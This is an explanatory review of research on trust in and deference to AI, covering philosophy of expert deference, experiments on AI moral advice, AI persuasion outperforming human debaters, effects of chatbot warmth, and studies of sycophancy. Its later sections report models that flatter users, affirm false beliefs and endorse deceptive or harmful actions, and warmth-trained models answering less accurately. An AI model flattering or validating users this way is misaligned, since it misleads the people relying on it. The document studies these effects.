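In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), a paper on deference to experts, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it themselves, as long as they have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so the experts depended on one another too. Someone who insisted on working everything out themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

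Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that when people conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons. If they weighed the two together, their own reasons would sometimes outweigh the authority's belief, and most of those departures would be mistakes. This view is attractive because, in the table above, the person is right in only 6 of 402 disagreements with the 99% system.

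Jennifer Lackey objects that people need their own reasons as a safeguard. If a trusted authority announces that some group of people deserves no moral concern, a follower whose own reasons no longer count has no basis for rejecting the claim. She also points out that an expert who abuses their trust can easily exploit such followers. Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh expert testimony as evidence, along with everything else they know.

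A defender of Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop regarding its source as an authority. People would then still use their own reasons to decide whom to trust, and set them aside only on the questions they leave to the authority. The remaining dispute is over how strange a claim must be before it counts against its source. This is hard to settle for a system more capable than humans, because some of its true claims and some of its false ones would look absurd to its users.

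The answer probably depends on how well people can test the system. Zagzebski's rule seems reasonable for software that calculates drug doses and has a long, audited record on that task. But nobody has a record showing that the AI chooses careers better than Maria does, so her conscientious judgement could not justify replacing her own reasons with the AI's advice. Lackey's worry is more serious for AI than for most human experts, since one system can advise millions of people and its users may know little about its maker's aims.

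### Moral advice

Many philosophers who accept deference about physics object to it about right and wrong. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Alison Hills argues that such a person lacks moral understanding because they don't grasp why the act is wrong, and so may not be able to judge the next case. Others argue that moral deference is inauthentic or shows a lack of virtue. Supporters of artificial moral advisers care more about how people act, and would accept some loss of understanding in return for better conduct.

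Some critics add that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech without concern for truth. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people can rely on it because they can check its readings. They have no agreed set of correct moral answers against which to check a model's advice. The case for deferring to a system that is right 90% of the time depends on knowing its accuracy, and no such figure exists for moral advice.

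People can still have a high opinion of an AI's moral reasoning. A machine passes a Turing test if judges cannot tell its answers from a human's. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) first ran a version in which participants judged whose answers were better. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the other. The participants did not know this, and only seven guessed that a machine was involved.

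Participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The preference was modest. On a scale from −10 (always choosing GPT-4) to +10 (always choosing the student), the median was −1.4 overall and −3 for intelligence. When participants then learned that one passage in each pair came from a computer, 80% picked it out more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary version of the test, possibly because its answers were noticeably better or longer.

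The human passages were the best of those written by 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 reasons better than a thoughtful adult or an ethicist. Most of the cases were also easy. Participants' attitudes did not match their ratings. They were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5) and doubted that a computer could ever surpass humans in moral intelligence (2.6).

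Landes and colleagues tested whether advice changed people's minds, which Aharoni and colleagues did not, in three experiments with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. The first experiment gave 189 people either selfish or generous advice on six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who received selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, yet the advice had about the same effect whoever they thought had written it.

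The second experiment tested whether a bad record would reduce the effect. Its 490 participants first asked an "AdviceAI" about problems of their own choosing. For half of them it gave absurd answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy three kinds of potted plant. These participants gave it terrible ratings. Both groups then received the same prepared advice about a dilemma, either selfish or generous. The two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart in the group with the good adviser and about 29 points apart in the group with the absurd one, a difference that could easily be chance.

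This matches what Jones and colleagues found with factual questions and no feedback, where a bad record made no difference either. People might have been judging the reasons they were given, which would be sensible even with an unreliable adviser. The third experiment tested this by giving 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones. The advice with no reasons, which made a recommendation and then restated the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons did not have a significantly larger effect. Ridiculous reasons, including a warning that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way.

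Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice once it seems good enough, without being convinced by its reasons. They use "defer" in a narrower sense, to mean taking a view because the adviser holds it. Their conclusion is plausible but not secure, because finding no difference doesn't prove that good reasons add nothing. The version with no reasons may also have contained one, since restating the dilemma reminds people of the extra $100, which is the main reason for the selfish choice.

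The result also seems to conflict with the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a conversation persuaded far more people than a one-line hint. One possible explanation is that people can learn something new from an argument about a physics puzzle, whereas everyone who reads the laptop dilemma already knows that money is useful and that promises matter.

Other research also finds a gap between trust in AI moral advice and its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. They moved further when the advice appealed to duties and rules than when it appealed to the best overall outcome. In four studies for a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that moral advice from AI and from humans had comparable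 effects. People seem to follow passable advice from almost anyone, so AI's influence over moral choices may not come from better moral reasoning.

### Persuasion by strong systems

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well strong AI models and skilled humans persuade people. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner was an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and the researchers did not say which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the average shift in agreement relative to that group.

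| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters had good reason to try hard, since they had voted on which policies to argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. 43 of them also had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching improved their results by only about one point, which could be chance. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group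 of persuaders. Switching sides is closer to deference than a small shift on a scale is, though it is still a change of opinion rather than a decision.

In another experiment, the AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

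The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. The AI's advantage therefore came mainly from saying more in the same time, and the experiments give little sign that it understood the issues better or had wiser views.

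Participants were also poor at telling whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of a single conversation with a persuasive AI seems to fade, but this may not hold for people who consult one every day.

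In an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes some models more persuasive than others by having 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

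Small models could also be made more persuasive. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of several replies would most change a person's mind, and used it to choose a small open model's replies. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So a person who finds an AI convincing can't conclude that it is especially capable.

People also can't assume that what an AI tells them is accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to aid persuasion, since another model was no more persuasive when told to invent information. The models apparently made more mistakes as they included more claims.

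### How far the results reach

None of these experiments used a system that exceeds human ability in every area. Aharoni and colleagues used GPT-4, and Landes and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The 2025 persuasion study ended that May, and its strongest models included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The 2026 study used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ended in May 2026. Stronger models have appeared since. The AI in the 2026 study outperformed experts at persuading people by text, which is a different skill from knowing what is true or what someone should do.

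The main problem in measuring overreliance is that researchers need an answer key or an expert to tell when the AI is wrong. Newer models alone will not solve this. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, has described a partial solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a subject on which a model knows more than its users but less than specialists. The users work with the model, and the specialists then judge the results. This can show how people behave with a system that knows more than they do, but it requires specialists who know more than the system.

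It is also unclear whether greater ability would make people defer more or less. A better record and better arguments should increase deference, often rightly, but fear or a sense of threat could reduce it. The persuasion experiments can't show how strong those reactions would be, because the researchers did not tell participants that they were talking to an AI, let alone one that had beaten world champions.

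Chess programs have played better than any human for years, and strong players routinely defer to a program's evaluation of a move they can't explain. Players can see that the programs deserve this trust because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Someone who takes an AI's advice about a career or a moral dilemma has no such result to judge the advice by.

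## What a friendly tone does to trust and advice-taking

When people can't check an AI's advice, the AI's manner is one of the few things they can judge it by. Most chatbots are friendly by default. This might make people more willing to take their advice, but there are also reasons to expect the opposite.

### Two predictions

An adviser may be wrong or may not care how things turn out. A friendly manner is little evidence that the adviser is right, but it may reassure people that the adviser means well. Maria might wonder whether the AI recommended the better-paid job because it would suit her or because most people want more money. If the AI had asked kindly about her friends and her current ward, she might assume it had her interests in mind and accept its recommendation more readily. On this view, people defer more to a warm AI than to an equally knowledgeable cold one.

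A competing prediction is that warmth doesn't help, and may even hurt, unless the adviser also seems competent. According to the stereotype content model, people tend not to defer to someone who seems warm but incapable. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Ralf Linne and colleagues in which sources who seemed competent but cold were more persuasive than sources who seemed warm but incompetent, among people who wanted to reach an accurate view. The paper also cites evidence that smiling emoticons in formal messages make the sender seem less competent but no warmer. Praise may also look like a sales technique.

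To tell these predictions apart, researchers need to vary an AI's warmth separately from its competence. They can then see whether warmth makes the AI seem less competent and whether it helps a capable AI more than an incapable one.

### How warmth and competence change trust

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues did this with 115 people, whose average age was 21, in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026). Each person had 18 exchanges with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about one randomly assigned topic: biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationship advice.

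For 58 of the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to minimal, medium or maximal, giving nine combinations. Every participant had two exchanges with each combination and then rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the ratings changed when warmth or competence rose from minimal to maximal.

| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
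| Trust | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Usefulness | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| Frustration | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Closeness | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Human-likeness | no clear effect | +1.3 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. The comparison is fair because the instructions raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence and warmth by similar amounts (3.0 and 2.8 points).

Kadambi and colleagues also reported standardised effect sizes (d) for competence of 0.62 for medium and 0.72 for maximal, both compared with minimal. A d is normally the difference divided by the spread in ratings. These figures can't have been calculated that way, because a two-point difference with a d of 0.62 would require a wider spread than a 7-point scale allows. They match a calculation based on the test statistic, so the differences in points are a better guide.

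Nearly all of the gain in trust came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. Making a moderately friendly chatbot as friendly as possible did not detectably raise trust further. Ordinary chatbots are rarely cold, so if people already find them moderately warm, extra warmth may do little for trust.

These results give some support to the prediction that warmth increases trust. They go against the prediction that warmth makes a chatbot seem less competent, since warm versions seemed slightly more competent than cold ones (by 0.4 points). There was also no sign that warmth increased trust more when the chatbot was competent. Kadambi and colleagues say that very friendly but incompetent versions seemed less human, but their own test found no clear interaction of this kind.

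The other 57 participants met a chatbot that varied in affective empathy, which means sharing someone's feelings, and cognitive empathy, which means understanding what they think and feel. Participants rated the versions with the most affective empathy 1.3 points warmer than those with the least, but trusted them no more. Cognitive empathy raised trust by about half a point. It may have done so by making the chatbot seem more capable, because it raised ratings of competence by 0.8 points but ratings of how well the chatbot understood others' thoughts and feelings by only 0.3. Warm versions also seemed slightly more competent, which could explain some of warmth's small effect on trust.

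Warmth had a clearer effect on how participants felt about the chatbot. It made the chatbot seem more human, which competence did not, and it increased closeness more than competence did. In the group that met different levels of warmth and competence, people who discussed personal topics (relationships or healthy living) rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.1 and their closeness to it at 2.5, compared with 3.3 and 1.7 for those who discussed history or biology. The detailed results show that personal topics raised these ratings overall, which is different from making a warm tone more effective. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes personal topics as amplifying the effects of warmth and empathy. Personal topics made no detectable difference to trust.

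Participants rated their trust but never had to decide whether to follow the chatbot's advice. They also encountered nine versions in quick succession, which would have made the differences in manner more obvious than they are to someone who uses one chatbot every day.

### An assistant that argues against experts

The experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* recorded decisions as well as trust. The researchers told 407 UK adults about a fictional city, Harborview, that faced worsening floods and was considering an automatic barrier system. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions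 again.

The assistant always used the same prepared arguments to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and only its presentation varied. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and its explanations were either general or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. In the warm versions, the assistant began by praising the question and added emojis. In the tailored versions, it said it would explain the issue in terms of the participant's background, then used analogies from it. For example, an accountant might read a comparison between flood risk and an item in a company's accounts.

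In this 2 × 2 design, two features with two settings each give four versions of the assistant, and each participant used one. Unlike a test of warmth alone, the design can show whether warmth has a different effect when the explanations are tailored. The table gives the average fall in confidence in the experts, in points, so higher numbers mean the assistant was more persuasive.

| | General explanation | Tailored explanation |
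|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plainest assistant persuaded people most. The researchers' statistical model, which also allows for participants' trust, personality and experience with AI, compares the other three versions with it. Warmth alone reduced persuasion by 7.16 points, and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.06. If these two losses simply added up, an assistant with both features would have been 14.22 points less persuasive than the plain one. It did much better than that, so the model includes a third number, +11.25, for the combination:

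effect of both = −7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

The warm, tailored assistant was therefore about 3 points less persuasive than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the two features cancelled most of the losses that each caused alone. The +11.25 measures that offset, not a gain over the plain assistant.

Averaged over the general and tailored versions, the warm tone reduced persuasion by about 2 points. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that warmth generally makes an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis made the general version seem less competent, and that personal references suited a warm assistant but seemed odd from a neutral one, but they did not test either explanation. The warm answers were also easier to read, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the separate effect of warmth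 was no longer clear.

Decisions changed much more than confidence. Average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60, but 57% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat (54% to 60% in each of the four versions). Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. The study had no group that reconsidered without talking to the assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. The experts also had no chance to reply. Still, random changes of mind would not have gone so much more in one direction.

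Tone made no detectable difference to these decisions. Across the tailored and general versions combined, 57% of people switched after talking to a warm assistant (86 of 151), and 57% did after talking to a neutral one (80 of 140). But these groups are small enough that warmth could still have raised or lowered switching by about 11 percentage points, which would matter a lot for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

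Yazan and colleagues also asked about two kinds of trust after the decision. What they call competent trust predicted switching, but emotional trust, meaning how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant, did not. To measure competent trust, they asked whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information, but not whether it knew the subject. Honesty and integrity are closer to good intentions than to ability, so the result may mean that people followed an assistant they believed was honest, not necessarily one they thought capable. The contrast between the two kinds of trust is uncertain anyway, because the scores were strongly related and the experiment did not show that one predicted switching better than the other.

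On this reading, the first prediction was half right. People who thought the assistant was honest switched more often, but a warm tone did not make them think it was more honest. Greetings and emojis are weak evidence of good intentions, since any company can add them. Another kind of warmth, such as asking careful questions about the person's situation, might have been more convincing.

The experiment was also a weak test of warmth because it compared a fairly warm assistant with a somewhat warmer one. Participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.5 out of 7 and the warm one's at 5.4, and Kadambi and colleagues had found that extra warmth added little trust in that range. Unlike Maria, participants also had nothing to lose if Harborview flooded and no reason to care whether the assistant was on their side.

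### Difficult questions with conflicting answers

An earlier experiment by the same team did find that warmth increased agreement with an AI. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India, but chatbots sometimes say the mosquito. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. For roughly half of the participants, the chatbot rewrote the same answers with "Amazing question!", emotional words and emojis. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

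Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would accept it from the warm one about two times in three. The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect was almost the same for correct answers as for incorrect ones, though for correct answers it fell just short of statistical significance. The effect of warmth was also not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. The most plausible interpretation is that warmth may have made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. This would still be a problem, because they would also agree more with its mistakes.

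Warmth did not detectably reduce accuracy, even if it led people to accept more wrong answers. One reason is that each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer would otherwise have picked another wrong one. The estimated effect on accuracy was negative, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it.

Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did, which suggests that checking was mostly a personal habit. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. If warmth mattered, it was probably when people had to choose between the chatbot's answer and something else they had found or believed.

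Yazan and colleagues describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of the seven saw its enthusiasm as a reason to distrust it, and three as a reason to trust it. But people leave many things out of a short written answer, so participants who didn't mention the tone may still have been aware of it.

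The quiz and flood budget results may be consistent despite appearing to conflict, because both are uncertain enough to be compatible with a small increase in agreement, perhaps five percentage points. The effect of tone could also differ between the tasks. In the quiz, participants often had two sources that disagreed and no way to settle the matter, so a pleasant manner could have influenced which one they followed. In the flood experiment, they had read a full set of arguments, so tone might have had little influence. Yazan and colleagues similarly propose that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain, and that being uncertain about a fictional budget bothered nobody. Testing this would require varying both uncertainty and warmth in the same experiment.

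In a 2025 experiment by Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Extroversion is not quite the same as warmth, but the result suggests that an adviser's manner can affect trust even when money is involved.

### Asking for money

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with an AI that represented a fictional wildlife charity. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate. There were eight versions of the AI, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational.

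People trusted the optimistic versions slightly more, thought them more competent, and felt noticeably better after talking to them. But they tended to donate slightly more to the pessimistic versions, which talked about loss and death and never mentioned hope. This difference was only borderline statistically significant. Perhaps a cheerful appeal makes the need seem less urgent, although tone made no clear difference to how much sympathy people reported for the cause.

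Optimism differs from warmth, since a person can deliver bad news kindly. The submissive versions may be closer to warmth. They spoke hesitantly and apologetically, and participants thought them slightly more benevolent than the authoritative ones, but they raised no more money. In general, participants who thought the AI more benevolent didn't donate more, once the researchers controlled for trust in the AI and its perceived competence.

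Donations did rise with trust, perceived competence and closeness. People gave about €1 more for each extra point of closeness, measured on a scale of increasingly overlapping circles. Feeling close to the AI may have made people give more, or people who were moved by the cause or generous in general may have felt closer to whoever was asking. The same problem affects a 2020 finding by Weiyan Shi and colleagues that people donated more to chatbots they perceived as warm and competent.

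Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, gave a charity's chatbot a name and a story to make it more personal. These made the chatbot seem more human, but they also gave people a more negative attitude towards it and didn't make them more willing to donate. With 76 participants divided among four versions, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on donations. Together, the charity experiments show that making an AI more pleasant or more human doesn't reliably make people do what it asks.

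### When friendliness goes too far

A chatbot can also lose trust by claiming a relationship with its user. *CompanionSim* (2026) showed people in the US simulated chats in which the chatbot acted like a companion to varying degrees. This behaviour did not raise emotional trust in the chatbot, and if anything lowered it slightly. When the chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user, participants trusted it less, both emotionally and in its competence, liked it less and found it less human-like. Older participants reacted worse than average to companionship behaviour as a whole, liking the chatbot and trusting its competence less.

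This shows that people can trust an AI less if it goes beyond a warm tone and seeks a relationship when they first meet it. It does not show that they would dislike the same behaviour from an AI they had chosen to talk to. People can find a declaration of friendship absurd in a stranger's chat but welcome it in their own after several weeks.

### Stakes and personal advice

If the second prediction is right, people should care less about an adviser's manner when a mistake would be serious. The best evidence here comes from a student thesis, so it deserves little weight. Su, in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, asked 227 US adults to read a conversation between an AI and a woman called Anna, who wanted advice about account security or about wearing a mask. The conversation had a supportive and a precise version, which gave the same advice.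 The supportive version increased emotional trust, but emotional trust predicted following the advice only when the risk was low. Trust in the AI's competence was the best predictor overall.

This pattern fits the idea that people will take a kind adviser's word on small matters but look for a competent adviser on large ones. But Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk stories and a college student in the low-risk ones, so her age changed along with the risk. Participants were also judging advice given to someone else, and might have responded differently if their own fear or wish for comfort had been involved.

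Surveys suggest a larger role for warmth than most of these experiments do. In a survey from China, cited by Yazan and colleagues, perceived warmth influenced trust in AI more than perceived competence did. Kadambi and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they varied the two directly. This is probably because people who already like and trust AI also describe it as warm, and a survey can't separate cause from effect. The experiments can, but they measure brief reactions to an unfamiliar AI, while survey respondents may be thinking of a chatbot they use every day.

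The largest gap in the evidence is on personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues recorded whether people followed advice about their own problems, but did not randomly vary how much the AI flattered them. Kadambi and colleagues randomly varied the AI's warmth and included relationship advice, but did not record whether anyone followed it. No experiment in this section both randomly varied the AI's tone and recorded whether people followed its personal advice, so these experiments can't show whether a kinder AI would have made Maria more likely to take the job.

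Most of these experiments also kept the substance of the advice the same while changing its tone. This is the right way to isolate the effect of tone, but training a model to be warmer may change what it tells people as well.

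## How training for warmth changes what the AI says

Companies often make a chatbot friendlier by training it further. If that training also makes its answers worse, making it friendlier could do harm even if a kind tone doesn't make people more willing to follow advice, because they would get worse advice from a system they like.

People soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep their relationships pleasant, and language models learn from what people write. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training models to sound caring makes them less accurate.

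### Retraining five models

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing the facts. Under the instructions given in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the new replies had to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance, acknowledgement of feelings and an inclusive "we".

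They then fine-tuned five models, training each finished model a little further on these replies. One was GPT-4o, and the others were smaller open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

The original and warm models answered 500 questions on each of three topics (trivia, common misconceptions and medicine) and 125 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The researchers added sentences to the questions that expressed an emotion, described the user's relationship with the AI, said how much the answer mattered, or stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. This gave 18 versions of each question. GPT-4o marked the 439,792 responses in the analysis as right or wrong, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

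| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average, with nothing added | 7.4 |
| User admires or defers to the AI | 5.2 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User sounds sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task, so even a modest rise in errors was a large relative increase, averaging about 60% across the four tasks. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for any task. The averages reach 10 points only when the user sounds sad or states a wrong belief, so the upper part of the range probably describes particular models on particular tasks.

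In the statistical model, the odds of a wrong answer are about 1.5 times as high after warmth training. An AI that got 20 questions in 100 wrong before the training would get about 28 wrong after it. A user who accepts half of the wrong answers they see would then accept 14 errors instead of 10. If the warm tone also led the user to accept two thirds of them, as the quiz by Yazan and colleagues tentatively suggested, the two effects would multiply and the user would accept about 19.

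The effect of sadness matters because people often turn to a chatbot when they feel low. But the evidence for it comes from a handful of sentences that the researchers wrote themselves, and anger and happiness did not clearly change the gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely, in relative terms, than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. If this increase covers the same errors as the 11-point gap in the table, the originals made these errors in roughly 27% of cases and the warm models in roughly 38%.

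Sycophancy explains only part of the problem. The warm models made about seven more errors per hundred questions even when the user had expressed no opinion, and the gap grew by only about four when the user stated a wrong belief. Some questions without a stated opinion still hint at an answer. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might say it is fascinating that coughing can sometimes bring relief. Trivia questions usually contain no such hint, and the warm models did worse on those too.

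### Was warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it teaches. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies tended to be less accurate, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect on accuracy only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

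In a more convincing check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. Retraining on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the warm models' higher error rates.

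This check can't show which part of the warm style was responsible. The instructions for warm replies asked for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and the instructions for cold replies removed both. A model trained to validate feelings may also validate beliefs, while one trained only to be polite and attentive might not. GPT-4o could also have softened some facts while rewriting the replies. The researchers compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch large changes but might miss subtle ones.

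In the same study, three models were instructed to be warm without being retrained. Their accuracy also fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. When users stated wrong beliefs, the Qwen model's accuracy fell by as much as 14 points. Many companies and users set a chatbot's manner through instructions like these, so the problem isn't limited to retrained models.

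This study shows that training a model for warmth can make its advice worse, but it did not have people read that advice and act on it. The evidence on how people respond to warm advice comes from other experiments.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A chatbot can take a user's side without sounding warm. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model excused the behavior in a detached, analytical tone, calling it "unconventional" but saying that it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

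In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving deception, illegality or other harm.

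The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, though news reports have treated it as a relative increase. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated there, and 49 is close to the average of the 48- and 51-point gaps.

That zero results from how the researchers chose the posts, so the 51% measures how often the models disagreed with Reddit when it blamed the poster. It doesn't show what the models would do with an ordinary mix of disputes. For general advice, the main measure excluded replies that took no explicit side, which left 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model. The researchers found the same pattern when they included the rest.

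In a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of how companies train models. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepting that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant. But helping in any of these roles would hardly require a model to endorse someone's plan to forge a supervisor's signature.

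### What agreement does to people

The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply saying they were either right or wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take either their side or the other side. The table shows how those who got the agreeable AI differed from those who got the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

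| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.1 (62%) | +1.6 (43%) | +1.0 (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.3 (28%) | −1.0 (21%) | −0.5 (10%) |

In the second study, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The label made no clear difference to either result. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. According to Stanford, participants rated the agreeable and critical AIs as equally objective.

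An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on trust. After discussing their own conflict, people rated the agreeable AI 8% higher for capability and reliability and 9% higher for integrity and good intentions. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the first imagined dispute study, the increases were 6%, 6% and 13%.

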